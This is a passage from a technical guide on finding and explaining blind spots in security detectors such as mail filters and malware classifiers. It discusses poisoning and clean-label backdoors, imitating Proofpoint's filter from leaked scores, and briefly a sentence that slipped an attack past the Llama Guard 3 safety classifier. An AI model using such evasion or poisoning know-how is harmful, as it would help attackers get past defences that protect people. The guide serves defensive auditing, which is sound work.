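6. Have a person or a language model read the top clusters and describe what their members have in common.

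Older methods vary these steps. Spotlight (d'Eon et al., 2021) searches the uncompressed vectors for regions where many similar inputs have large errors. Domino (Eyuboglu et al., 2022) takes its vectors from CLIP, a separate model trained on pictures with captions. Because CLIP can compare a picture with a phrase, Domino can also suggest wording for the description.

Testing such methods requires models whose blind spots are known, so Plumb and colleagues planted blind spots in theirs. They generated pictures of simple shapes, trained 100 models to detect whether a square was present, and mislabeled every training picture of certain kinds, such as those with both a square and a circle. Each model had one to three blind spots, and each method could propose ten groups of pictures. A blind spot counted as found if the groups that lay at least 80% within it together covered at least 80% of it.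 The researchers repeated the test with photographs of everyday scenes and lowered both thresholds to 50%.

| Method | Blind spots found, simple shapes | Blind spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

Even under the easier requirements, the best method found fewer than half of the blind spots in photographs. All the methods got worse when a model had more blind spots, often because they merged two into one group. Most also had more trouble with narrowly defined blind spots. If such a search finds nothing, that is therefore only weak evidence that a detector has no blind spots.

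A successful search for misses can also make a blind spot look worse than it is. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises 90% of the pictures showing zebras with people. An algorithm that searches for errors may return only the other 10%, and the user will conclude that the model fails on all such pictures. Similarly, ten missed mails with quoted conversations could suggest that the detector misses all such mails when it actually misses 26.5% of them.

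### Whether people can use the groups

The last step, describing a group, is hard. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs in which a model had missed an object such as a train or a giraffe. Each student saw 12 groups and wrote down where they thought the model did badly, for example on broccoli on a pizza. The researchers then collected photographs matching each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than usual for that object.

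The students described Domino's groups correctly 73% of the time, PlaneSpot's 49% of the time, and groups that were just random samples of the model's misses about 35% of the time. Only Domino's lead over the random samples was statistically significant. PlaneSpot had found the most blind spots in the 2022 test on photographs from the same collection, so a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee that people will draw the right conclusions. The students' success with some of the random samples suggests that a team with no special software can learn something by reading its misses, as long as it checks every idea.

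Students were no more likely to describe a group correctly when it looked uniform. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures matched a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the groups from the two algorithms. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups. Two people at the company should describe each group separately, and the team should test both descriptions.

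### Current methods

Most newer methods try to make the groups more uniform or the descriptions more reliable. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, look for a set of inputs that has large errors and whose members are also close neighbours. With $l_i$ as the model's error on input $i$, and $q_{ij}$ equal to 1 if input $j$ is among the nearest neighbours of input $i$ and 0 otherwise, their algorithm chooses weights $w_i$ between 0 and 1 to maximise

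$$\sum_i w_i l_i + \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j q_{ij}, \qquad \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n.$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much closeness matters, and $\alpha$ limits the group to a chosen share of the $n$ inputs. The usual measure for such methods is precision at 10, the share of a group's ten most typical members that belong to a known error group. On 886 image test cases, the method scored 47% to 61%, depending on the type of error group, and Domino scored 36% to 53%.

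Yu and colleagues also tested a model that flags toxic comments, which is one of the few tests on a detection model for text. The model caught 61.2% of toxic comments overall, but only 25.2% of those in the group that the algorithm found. In Domino's group it caught 56.1%, close enough to the overall rate that the group would hardly have stood out. To describe the first group, the researchers gave ChatGPT ten comments from it and ten ordinary toxic ones, then checked its answer by reading comments. The group mostly contained comments that defended minorities, and they concluded that the model tends to classify such comments as harmless. Ten comments are a small sample, so the natural check would be to collect new toxic comments that fit the description and count how many the model misses.

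*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with the descriptions instead. A language model proposes conditions that might cause errors, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person. A second model scores how well each object in a picture fits each condition, and the researchers keep the conditions for which the error rate rises with the fit. On the researchers' own test collection, precision at 10 was 0.73, against 0.63 for HiBug2, an earlier method that tags pictures and tries combinations of tags. The number of suggestions matters more to anyone who has to check them. HiBug2 produced 3,666 groups, of which 36% matched a real weakness, while the new method produced 102, of which 74% matched.

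However, the test collection was easier than real data. Wherever a model had made an error outside the known error groups, Zhang and colleagues replaced its answer with the correct one. This gave them a clean standard for comparison, but it removed the one-off misses, which a security team has to tell apart from blind spots. The 74% therefore probably overstates how well the method would work on real data.

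*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) works with models that first decide which named concepts are present in a picture, such as "lake" or "medium size", and then use those concepts to reach a verdict. It clusters a model's errors by the concepts behind them, so each group comes with an explanation drawn from the model itself. Precision at 10 ranged from 0.78 to 1.00 on four image collections, compared with 0.41 to 0.86 for Domino on the same models. The method needs a model of this type and a good list of concepts, which few security products have. It also clusters only the errors, so to calculate a miss rate, a security team would have to count the similar attacks that the model caught.

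Scores from different papers aren't comparable. On the same collection of bird pictures, Domino's precision at 10 is 1.00 in Zhang and colleagues' table and between 0.53 and 0.72 in Konforti and colleagues'. The later paper divided the data differently to keep information about the known error groups from leaking into the choice of settings, which may explain part of the gap.

### From images to security data

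Nearly all of these results come from images, though *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a benchmark for language tasks and a method for text classifiers. The tests described above leave several things unknown about mail, malware and network traffic.

The vectors may not contain the right information. A general language model may place two emails close together because both are about invoices, even though one has a forged header. No clustering method can find a blind spot tied to a feature that the vectors leave out. In the 2022 benchmark, all the methods were worse at finding blind spots that depended on where an object was in the picture, and results for the two that used vectors from an outside model varied more with the type of feature. Since nobody has shown which vectors work best for phishing, a team could run the search twice, once with the detector's own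 vectors and once with a list of technical features.

Near-copies from one campaign are a problem here too, because a hundred of them form a tight cluster. Joyce and colleagues left out near-duplicates from the same week when they built EMBER2024, and a team should do the same before clustering.

The biggest difference between an image collection and a company's data is probably the labels. Every picture in the collection is labelled, so every error is visible. A company has labels only for the attacks it caught and the few misses it discovered. If employees rarely report phishing mails that contain a quoted conversation, most misses of that kind will be absent from the data the algorithm clusters, and the filter will appear to catch nearly all such mails. The audits and second detectors therefore have to come before the clustering.

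### Luck, and how to rule it out

Three misses in a group of 20 look striking when the filter misses only 2% of phishing overall. If the group were no different from the rest, the number of misses $X$ would follow a binomial distribution, and the chance of three or more would be

$$P(X \ge 3) = 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{2} \binom{20}{j}\, 0.02^{\,j}\, 0.98^{\,20-j} \approx 0.007.$$

That would be convincing if the team had looked at only one group. If an algorithm has searched 300 groups of this size, about two of them should contain three or more misses by luck alone. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of groups, which gives 0.00017. Three misses are far too few to meet this threshold, and four are still too few, with a $p$ of 0.0006, so the group would need five.

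The count should also leave out the miss that started the search, if the team built the group around it. That leaves two misses among 19 mails and a $p$ of about 0.055, which isn't significant even if the team tested only one group.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the groups by $p$-value, compares the smallest with 0.00017, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on, and keeps every group up to the last one that passes. It limits the expected share of false leads among the groups it keeps, rather than the chance of keeping any false lead, so it suits a team that will retest its leads. Zhang and colleagues report that their results remained stable under this correction.

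The evidence for the quoted conversation is much stronger. The filter missed 53 of 200 such mails. With a base rate of 2%, $p$ is below $10^{-40}$, which would survive a correction for any realistic number of groups. The correction is hardly needed, because the team already suspected the conversation from its experiments on the fake invoice before it counted anything. However, the 2% is uncertain because the team searched the conversation mails much more thoroughly than the others, which alone would make their miss rate look higher. A more cautious base rate is 5.8%, based on the random audit's upper limit of about 600 misses and the 9,800 phishing mails that the filter caught. Against that rate, $p$ is still below $10^{-18}$. These $p$-values are too small because mails from the same campaign aren't independent, but the 53 misses come from 19 campaigns, so a few templates can't explain them.

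No correction is quite enough when an algorithm has drawn the groups around the misses. PlaneSpot uses the model's scores to decide where a cluster ends, and nobody can count how many other clusters it might have drawn. The solution is to test the group's description on fresh data. Suppose the group of 20 consists of phishing mails with a calendar invitation. The team writes that description down, waits for next month's mails and counts all the phishing that fits it, both caught and missed. It must search for misses as hard in this group as elsewhere. This is a single comparison, so the threshold is 0.05 again. If 40 fresh phishing mails fit the description, the team could require at least three misses. A group with a true miss rate of 2% would reach that by luck 4.6% of the time, and one with a true rate of 15% would reach it 95% of the time.

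A team that can't wait a month can split its existing mails in two, search one half and test on the other. It should keep each campaign in one half, or near-copies of the same mail will appear in both and make the finding look confirmed. Searching older mails and testing on newer ones is better than splitting at random, because it also shows whether the weakness lasts. The group's miss rate will usually be lower on the fresh data, because the team picked the group for its high rate in the search.

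The company waits, and the next month the filter misses 1 of the 40 phishing emails with a calendar invitation and 44 of the 170 with a quoted conversation.

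## Find the cause of the miss

Phishing mails that include the quoted conversation still get past the model a month after the team found the pattern. The tests so far don't explain why the model learned to miss them, and the repair depends on the reason. Correcting training labels won't help if the labels were already right, and fresh training data may do harm if somebody is planting examples in it.

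Five causes are worth checking:

| Cause | Misses it predicts | Check that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut: a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no necessary link to malice | Attacks of many kinds escape once they have the feature, and harmless inputs that lose it cause more false alarms | Count the feature under each training label, then add it and remove it |
| Thin coverage: too few training examples like the missed input | Misses lie far from all training examples and occur from the model's first day in use | Measure the distance to the nearest training examples |
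| Drift: change over time in the inputs a model sees, which makes its training data less representative | The model catches older attacks but misses more and more of the newer ones | Train on earlier months and test on later ones |
| Wrong training labels | Misses resemble attacks that somebody labelled harmless | Have people relabel the nearest training examples |
| Backdoor: a weakness planted through tampered training, set off by a trigger the attacker knows | Attacks with one odd combination of features escape, and everything else looks normal | Trace where the examples with that combination came from, and retrain without that source |

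Shortcuts and thin coverage can overlap. A quoted conversation can only become a shortcut if few phishing mails in the training data had one, which is itself a gap in coverage. But a shortcut also requires many harmless mails with a quoted conversation, whereas under thin coverage the training data contains hardly any mails with one, harmless or phishing.

### Features tied to one label

A team with access to the training data can look for shortcuts without touching the model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, did this for 19 public collections of encrypted network traffic. For each field in a data packet, they calculated how much knowing its value reduces the uncertainty about the label. This quantity is the mutual information $I(X;Y)$ between the field $X$ and the label $Y$. Fields with many different values can score highly by chance, so they used an adjusted version:

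$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I(X;Y) - \mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]}{\max\{H(X), H(Y)\} - \mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]}.$$

$\mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]$ is the value expected with randomly shuffled labels, and $H$ is the total uncertainty about the field or the label. A result near 0 means no more association than chance, and 1 is the maximum. A field near the top of the list is suspect if nothing about the task explains its connection with the label. An example is the hardware address of the computer that recorded the traffic.

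Some strong associations are genuine, so Wang and colleagues treat a high value as necessary but not sufficient for a shortcut. They confirm a suspected shortcut by masking the field and measuring the effect on accuracy. But a high value isn't always necessary when the search checks one field at a time, because two features can each be unrelated to the label and still determine it together. Similarly, when two switches control a staircase light, you can't work out whether the light is on from the position of just one.

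In the invented company's training data, 400,000 of the 2 million legitimate mails contained a long quoted conversation, as did 120 of the 100,000 phishing mails. So 99.97% of the mails with such a conversation were legitimate. This makes the quoted conversation a likely cause of the miss, but counting mails in the training data can't show what the model does with a quoted conversation.

### Dividing a score among features

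Feature attribution estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the model's score. The most widely used method, SHAP, borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the score when each one joins. For feature $i$ in a set $D$ of $d$ features,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

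where $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are known. The invented fake delivery notice scored 0.60 with neither its legal footer nor its file-sharing link, 0.33 with only the footer, 0.43 with only the link, and 0.20 with both. The footer lowers the score by 0.27 if it joins first and by 0.23 if it joins second, so its SHAP value is −0.25. The link's value is −0.15. Together they account for the whole drop from 0.60 to 0.20.

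Two features need only four scores, but thousands of features have too many combinations to try, so software estimates the values. Someone also has to choose what the model receives in place of a missing feature. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) shows that this choice can change the answer. One option is to use the feature's value from other files. But the features of a program file depend on one another, so this produces combinations that no real program would have, and the model's response to them may have little to do with real malware.

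The alternative is to average the scores of real files that share the known features. This can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Suppose a mail filter reads only the text $B$ and ignores the subject line $R$. Its average score is 0.40, but mails with "Re:" in the subject average 0.20 because their texts are more ordinary (invented figures). The SHAP value of the subject line is then

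$$\phi_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid R] - \mathbb{E}[f]\bigr) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.20 - 0.40) = -0.10.$$

In another collection, where phishers often write "Re:", emails like these might average 0.60. The subject line's value would then be +0.10, even though the filter still doesn't use it.

A feature that the model relies on can also get little credit. If $m$ features carry the same information and the model uses only one of them, each gets $1/m$ of the credit. Mohseni and colleagues tested this prediction on two malware detectors by adding redundant features. The features that the detectors used lost credit at close to the predicted rate, while the detectors performed as well as before.

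Integrated gradients is another attribution method, designed for neural networks. It starts from a blank input $x'$ and moves towards the real input $x$ in small steps. At each step it measures how strongly the score would respond to a slight change in each part of the input, then averages the results:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

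Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, applied it to two networks that read the raw bytes of Windows programs. They measured how much of the attribution fell on each part of 210 malicious and 210 harmless files.

| Part of the file | MalConv, harmless files | MalConv, malware | BBDNN, harmless files | BBDNN, malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
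| Program code | 53.9% | 51.1% | 48.0% | 55.3% |
| Unused space between sections | 25.7% | 9.1% | 40.8% | 11.2% |
| Header kept only for old systems | 4.9% | 7.1% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Data appended at the end | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Unused space has no function in a program, so a share of 41% is a good reason to suspect a shortcut. It isn't proof, because Perasso and colleagues didn't alter the space to see whether any verdict changed. The shares also come from squared values, so they don't show whether a part raised or lowered the score. The harmless files all came from the system folder of one fresh Windows installation, so they may be unusually alike.

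MalConv reads only the first megabyte of a file, and BBDNN only the first 100 kilobytes. Most of the files were longer than a megabyte, so the networks often never received the appended data. The zeros for appended data therefore don't show that the networks would ignore it in a short file.

### Trees that imitate the model

Attribution explains one verdict at a time. To describe a model's behaviour as a whole, a team can fit a decision tree, which reaches a verdict through yes-or-no questions about features. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) introduces a tool called Trustee that does this. Trustee trains trees on the model's verdicts instead of the true labels, so they learn to copy the model, including its mistakes. It repeats this on different samples, selects the tree that agrees best with the others, and cuts it down to the branches that handle the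 most inputs. The tree's fidelity is how closely its verdicts match the model's.

The best-known result concerns Heartbleed, an attack on a flaw in web servers. The attacker sends a short message but states a much greater length, and a vulnerable server replies with that many bytes, including private data from its memory. Jacobs and colleagues trained a detector on CIC-IDS-2017, a public collection of simulated attacks, and it caught every Heartbleed attack in the test data. The full decision tree built to imitate the detector had 899 nodes. Cut to its top three branches, the tree identified Heartbleed by a single test of whether the largest packet from the server exceeded about 12,000 bytes.

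That rule seems sensible because Heartbleed works by making the server send an oversized reply. When the researchers removed this feature, another one, the total time between the server's packets, separated the attacks from other traffic almost as well. The simulated attacker had never closed the connection between messages, which made this total very high. The researchers then generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool, but closed the connection once the server had leaked data. The replies were about as large as before, but the total time was much shorter, and the detector missed all 1,000 attacks.

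The tree's top question would have caught these attacks, so the detector must have needed something besides a large reply. The total time is the obvious candidate, though closing a connection early probably changes other features too, such as its duration. The experiment therefore shows that the detector misses this kind of attack, but not which feature is responsible. Thin coverage in the training data may also have contributed. The quarter of the data set aside for testing contained only three Heartbleed attacks, which suggests that about nine were left for training. The researchers balanced the training data by repeating rare attacks, which added no variety.

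Another of their cases shows that a tree can copy a model's verdicts perfectly and still give the wrong reasons for them. A neural network distinguished VPN traffic, which travels through an encrypted tunnel, from other traffic using the first 784 bytes of each session. A tree that used only three of those bytes reproduced all the network's verdicts. The researchers found that about 90% of the VPN samples lacked a header that all the other samples had, so the same position in the file held different information for the two kinds of traffic. They then changed those three bytes in the VPN samples to resemble other traffic, which, according to the tree, should have made the network misclassify all of them.

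| Bytes changed | Network's average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| The three in the tree | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

The network could use many other signals in place of the three bytes, all created by the same missing header. The broader explanation was right, since altering the start of the file brought the network's accuracy down to chance. But a team that stopped investigating after the tree and removed only the three bytes would not have fixed the problem.

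A third detector had the same problem on a larger scale. It used 4,480 features, each a single bit from the first packets of a connection. The researchers repeatedly deleted the most important features and retrained it until only one optional field was left, and its F1 score was still 0.990. On real traffic from a university campus, it missed 86% of port scans, in which an attacker checks which services a computer offers. Most port scans in the training data consisted of one packet, so the detector could recognize them by the missing second packet, but most scans on campus had a second packet.

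### Explanations of missed messages

SHAP can suggest a plausible cause that nobody has tested. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) trained three language models to separate spam and phishing from legitimate mail. The best, based on Google's Gemma 2 9B, reached an F1 of 0.913 on a mixture of three collections. The researchers then used SHAP to see which words had influenced its mistakes. Their worked example of a miss was a newsletter about computer security, in which the words "Security" and "Industry News" pushed the verdict towards legitimate and outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR". They concluded that the model treats a professional style as a sign of legitimacy and therefore fails on phishing written in a professional tone.

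The conclusion may be right, but the example is a newsletter rather than a phishing mail, and "Security" and "Industry News" indicate its topic as much as its tone. Bobe and colleagues chose the cases by hand and did not test the effect of changing the tone. They could have taken phishing mails that the model catches, written a formal and a casual version of each with the same length, links and requests, and compared how often the model missed each version.

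In another experiment, they did vary single features, adding a generic greeting, a suspicious link or urgent language to a legitimate email. They then examined how attention heads, small components of the network that relate words to one another, responded. For example, one head connected the word "here" to a suspicious address. This shows that the head responds to such links, but they would have had to switch the head off to learn whether the verdict depends on it.

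In *X-MAP*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for patterns across many errors instead of relying on a few chosen examples. They calculate SHAP values for every message and sort the most influential features into ten topics, each a set of features that tend to act together. They then average the topics across correctly classified messages to get one profile for spam and another for legitimate messages. If the model passes a message that differs strongly from the legitimate profile, that message may be a miss.

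Zhang and colleagues found that a simple text-message classifier's misses were on average more than twice as far from the legitimate profile as correctly passed messages (0.121 against 0.054 on their measure of difference). But an uncertainty score based on the classifier's output found the misses better than X-MAP did. To catch 95% of them, X-MAP set aside about 36% of the correctly passed messages, compared with 22% for the uncertainty score. The uncertainty score might do worse on detectors like those Biswas tested, whose misses mostly scored near zero. X-MAP is more useful for suggesting possible causes, because an analyst can read which topics the misses have in common. Zhang and colleagues didn't change the words in a topic to see whether the misses disappeared.

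The usual way to test whether an attribution matches the model's behaviour, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), is to remove the features with the highest attributions and measure how far the prediction drops. A companion test keeps only those features. But *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that different tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A security team can avoid that disagreement by testing only whether changing the suspected feature changes the verdict on attacks that still work.

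### Unfamiliar attacks

If no feature explains the misses, the model may have seen too few similar examples in training. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) compares a malware detector trained on 17 families of closely related programs with one trained on a more varied collection. Each did well on test files from its own collection, with an F1 of 0.996 for the first and 0.987 for the second. On each other's test files, the detector trained on 17 families missed 72% of the malware and its F1 fell to 0.43, while the other missed 12%.

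To check for thin coverage, the team finds the training examples closest to a missed attack, using vectors as in the search for error groups. If even the closest are much farther away than the usual distance between training examples, the model had little similar data to learn from. If they are close, the team reads them and checks their labels and dates.

Drift also leaves new attacks far from the training data, but the model once did better. To measure drift, the team trains a version of the model on data up to June, for example, then tests it separately on July, August and September. A miss rate that climbs each month is evidence of drift. A random split hides this because it puts later attacks into the training data. Košťál and Jureček had to split their files without regard to time because they had no discovery dates, and they warn that this may have inflated their scores. The team can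 also test the model on older attacks of the same kind that it never trained on. If it catches those but misses the new ones, drift is likely, and if it misses both, the gap was there from the start.

Some tools automate the comparison with training data. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, examine two of them. CADE trains a neural network to place inputs with the same label close together. It then compares an input's distance $d$ from the centre of a class with the median distance $\tilde d$ of that class's training examples:

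$$A = \frac{|d - \tilde d|}{b\,\tilde d},$$

where $b$ is a constant. An input with a high $A$ for every class resembles none of them. Transcendent calculates what share of a class's training examples fit the class as badly as the new input does. If only 2% of the harmless training files fit that badly, a new file labelled harmless by the model deserves a second look.

Yang and colleagues trained malware detectors on older files, tested them on files from two months later, and assumed that an analyst would inspect the 500 that looked most drifted. Malware altered to fool the detector could often avoid inspection too, as could malware that used a planted trigger. When CADE measured drift, altering a file more heavily sometimes made it more likely to be inspected, because it looked less like any training example. A drift alarm can therefore reveal unfamiliar inputs, but the absence of an alarm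 doesn't rule out deliberate evasion or a backdoor.

### Unfamiliar or evasive?

Among inputs that confuse a detector, unfamiliar ones may be far more common than deliberate tricks. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a commercial system that recognises phishing websites by their appearance. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and sent 9,174 to human analysts because it was uncertain about them. Two of the researchers looked through the screenshots for signs of evasion and stopped when they had found 100 possible cases, after about 4,600 pages. The rest looked unlike the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo, which is drift, or because it kept changing its background, as Netflix did, which is more a matter of thin coverage.

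In the 100 possible cases, the phishers used simple methods. They restyled the company's name on 25 pages, blurred its logo on 23 and cropped images on 20, and some pages combined several methods. Phishers have used such methods for decades to stop software from reading text in images. None of these methods requires the calculations assumed in most research on attacking models.

However, the sample can't show what share of all misses is deliberate. It contains only pages the system was uncertain about. A really successful trick would have made the system confident that the page was harmless, so the page would never have reached the analysts.

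Intent is also hard to prove from a page. A blurred logo could be a trick or a careless copy. Apruzzese and colleagues add that even when a page is clearly evasive, only the attacker could say for certain whether the evasion came from an algorithm or an educated guess. A team should record what the input contains and what the model does with it, and draw no conclusion about intent without other evidence.

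### Attacks labelled harmless

Wrong labels can create a severe blind spot without affecting the usual scores. Košťál and Jureček simulated a company that labels new training files with another detector and so copies that detector's misses. When the training data contained no malware altered to evade detection, 26.1% of such malware got past their model. When altered malware mislabelled as harmless made up 0.5% of the training data, 92.8% got past, while the F1 on ordinary test files stayed at 0.996.

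The same files improved the model when their labels were correct. On the collection with 17 families, they still helped when 10% had the wrong label, but made the model worse at 20% or more. On the more varied collection, the model tolerated 20%. A company that trains on another product's verdicts should therefore have people check a sample of the files labelled harmless, especially those closest to known misses. If correcting those labels and retraining removes the misses, the wrong labels caused them.

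A model can help choose which labels to check, but people still have to check them. Bobe and colleagues used their best model to flag every label in the three mail collections that conflicted with a confident prediction. It flagged 9,834 of 54,743 labels, or 18%, which they present as potential errors that people still need to verify. They describe all of these as mails that the model classified as spam despite a "legitimate" label. Yet 4,038 came from a collection that they say contains only phishing. If that collection does contain only phishing, the model may have classified those mails as legitimate, and many of the supposed label errors could be its own misses.

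### Weaknesses planted in training

A backdoor can leave overall accuracy and the average miss rate almost unchanged because ordinary test data rarely contain the trigger. The quoted conversations likewise had little effect on the invented company's average miss rate. If no test input contains the trigger, the test can't reveal the backdoor.

Checking labels may not help either. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks in which somebody adds harmless, correctly labelled files containing a trigger to the training data, so the model learns to associate the trigger with harmless files. When such files made up 1% of the training data, accuracy on ordinary files stayed around 98%. The share of previously detected malware that escaped with the trigger ranged from about 3% to 99%, depending on the attack's design. The researchers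 changed lists of features rather than working programs, so a real attacker might find the attack harder to carry out.

They also tested automatic searches for unusual training examples. One found nearly all the planted files when the trigger used rare values, but few or none when its values resembled those of ordinary files. A clean result from such a search is therefore weak evidence that the data are safe.

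The team can start by listing features that several missed attacks share and that are rare elsewhere, then look for the same combination in the training data. It needs a record of where each training example came from, when it arrived and who labelled it. If most of the examples with that combination came from one outside feed or arrived within a few days, the team should retrain the model without them and test it again on the missed attacks. If the retrained model detects those attacks, that is strong evidence that the removed examples caused the weakness, but not that anyone planted them. Customers of a commercial product usually can't inspect its training data and would have to ask the vendor to do this.

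### The cause in the invented filter

The company works through the five causes (all figures invented). The quoted conversations in the legitimate training mails came from thousands of senders over three years, so a backdoor is unlikely. Employees read the 200 mails closest to the misses that were labelled harmless and find two that are phishing. Correcting those labels and retraining makes no noticeable difference.

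The team then runs the model on 40 phishing mails that contain conversations and date from the training period but weren't in the training data. The model misses 11, or 27.5%, about the same rate as for current mails. Drift has made such mails more common, from 0.12% of phishing in the training data to about 2% today, but it hasn't made the model worse at detecting them.

The remaining possible causes are a shortcut and thin coverage. The random text in the carry-over test was at least as unfamiliar to the model as a phishing mail with a conversation, yet it hid few attacks, so a shortcut is more likely. To test this, the team trains a version of the model without most of the legitimate mails that contain conversations, so that conversations are equally rare under both labels. As a control, it trains another version after removing the same number of legitimate mails at random. It sets each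 version's threshold so that both have the same rate of false alarms on mails without conversations.

The version trained without conversations misses only 9 of last month's 170 phishing mails with a conversation, while the control misses 45. This shows that the many legitimate conversations in the training data made the filter more likely to let such mails through. If the problem were thin coverage, removing conversations should have made the filter no better, and perhaps worse. The company couldn't use the version trained without conversations, because it flags too many genuine replies between colleagues.

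## Judge whether an attacker could cause the miss on demand

Knowing why a quoted conversation makes the filter more likely to pass a mail helps the company choose a repair, but the urgency depends on whether a phisher could use the weakness deliberately. The phisher would have to add a conversation without spoiling the fraud, find out that it helps, keep going despite the mails that the filter still catches, and get past the other defenses. An attacker who can't produce the feature that causes the miss can't use the blind spot on demand. Poor feedback, losing many mails to the filter, and strong defenses elsewhere usually only make the attack harder.

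### Producing the feature without spoiling the attack

Anyone can type a conversation between two managers under a fake invoice, and the August campaign that Microsoft detected shows that phishers already do. Other features are harder to use. If a filter missed more phishing from domains registered ten years ago, a phisher would have to buy or hijack an old domain. If it missed more phishing without links, a phisher who needs the victim to open a fake login page would gain nothing.

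Ways of fooling a face check can differ just as much in price. Busch puts the cost of a custom silicone mask at over $3,000. Make-up costs far less, though imitating a particular face with it takes skill. Make-up is also hard to detect because genuine users wear it too. Phishers get the same advantage from quoted conversations, since the company can't simply block every email that contains one.

A feature that gets an attack past the model can also make the victim less likely to fall for it. The "training example" sentence that got an attack past Llama Guard 3 might have this effect, whereas a conversation in which two managers approve a payment should make an invoice more believable.

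To check this, the company asks an employee from another department to play the attacker (all figures for the company are again invented). She knows nothing about the filter and may use only the company's public website. In one afternoon she writes 20 fake invoices, each with its own conversation. The filter flags all 20 without the conversations but misses six with them. With so few mails, the 95% interval for the miss rate is wide, from 12% to 54%, but it includes the 29% from the carry-over test. The result also shows that an outsider's text can get past the filter. An accounts clerk who reads the six missed mails says she might have paid four of the invoices.

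### Finding out that it works

Attackers often can't see what a model decided. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system invisible if the people it acts on notice its output only indirectly, perhaps after a long delay or mixed with the effects of other components. They examined phishing pages that one such system, a commercial detector, was uncertain about. To learn how it classified a page, a phisher would have to subscribe to the product, open the page, and wait to see whether it appeared on a blocklist. Even then, the phisher wouldn't know the score or which change to the page had affected the result.

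Mail systems can reveal more. For example, an out-of-office reply shows the sender that a mail reached an inbox. The best-documented leak involved Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial mail filter that wrote its scores into the technical headers of the mails it processed. Security researchers Pearce and Landers (2019) collected these scores and trained a model to imitate the filter. They published the code in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, along with their talk at the DerbyCon security conference.

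An attacker with an imitation of the detection model has little need for feedback from the real one. They can score any number of draft emails without the vendor seeing, learn which words improve the score, and send a victim only the most promising drafts.

According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, the weakness affected versions up to 8 September 2019 and let an attacker write emails that received better scores. The entry lists delivering malicious emails as the attacker's goal but doesn't state whether anyone achieved it. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, reports that the researchers got malicious emails past the live system. Neither record includes a success rate, so the case shows that the method can work but not how often.

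Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepts that the scores leaked but disputes how useful they were to an attacker. It says that the researchers modelled an interim score from a spam engine called MLX, and that the product doesn't use this score directly to block spam. Proofpoint updates its spam rules every five minutes. It says that the vast majority of customers also run a newer engine, which adjusts its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. Other engines handle viruses and malware. The attack also depended on bounce messages. If a customer's mail server accepted mail for an address that didn't exist, it could return the mail to the sender with the scores in its headers. Proofpoint advised customers to turn on a setting that rejects such mail earlier, and said they could also remove the scores from the headers.

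Proofpoint's strongest argument is its newer engine, because scores that an attacker collects from nonexistent addresses reveal little about how the filter treats a particular employee. The argument about the interim score is weaker. A score that doesn't block mail directly can still influence the final decision, or rise and fall with it, and either would make an imitation useful. Frequent updates help only if they change the behaviour that the imitation has learned. In the invented filter, the model would still trust quoted conversations even if new rules against particular campaigns arrived every five minutes. Proofpoint's response contains no test results showing how much each defence reduced the attack's success.

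Proofpoint rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or low, on CVSS, the usual severity scale for software flaws. The breakdown of the rating lists a complex attack, working attack code, a low loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity. So the rating covers the leaked scores but not any phishing that gets through because of them. If Proofpoint had also counted a low loss of integrity, the rating would have been 4.8, which is medium. A team that relies on a vendor's severity rating should check which harm the vendor rated.

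The invented company sends test mails to addresses that don't exist and finds no scores in the replies. A phisher would therefore have to rely on out-of-office replies and victims' answers to learn which mails got through. This makes the weakness harder to discover by experiment, but a phisher who adds conversations for another reason, or copies someone else's mail, benefits from the weakness without having to discover it.

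### What the attempts cost

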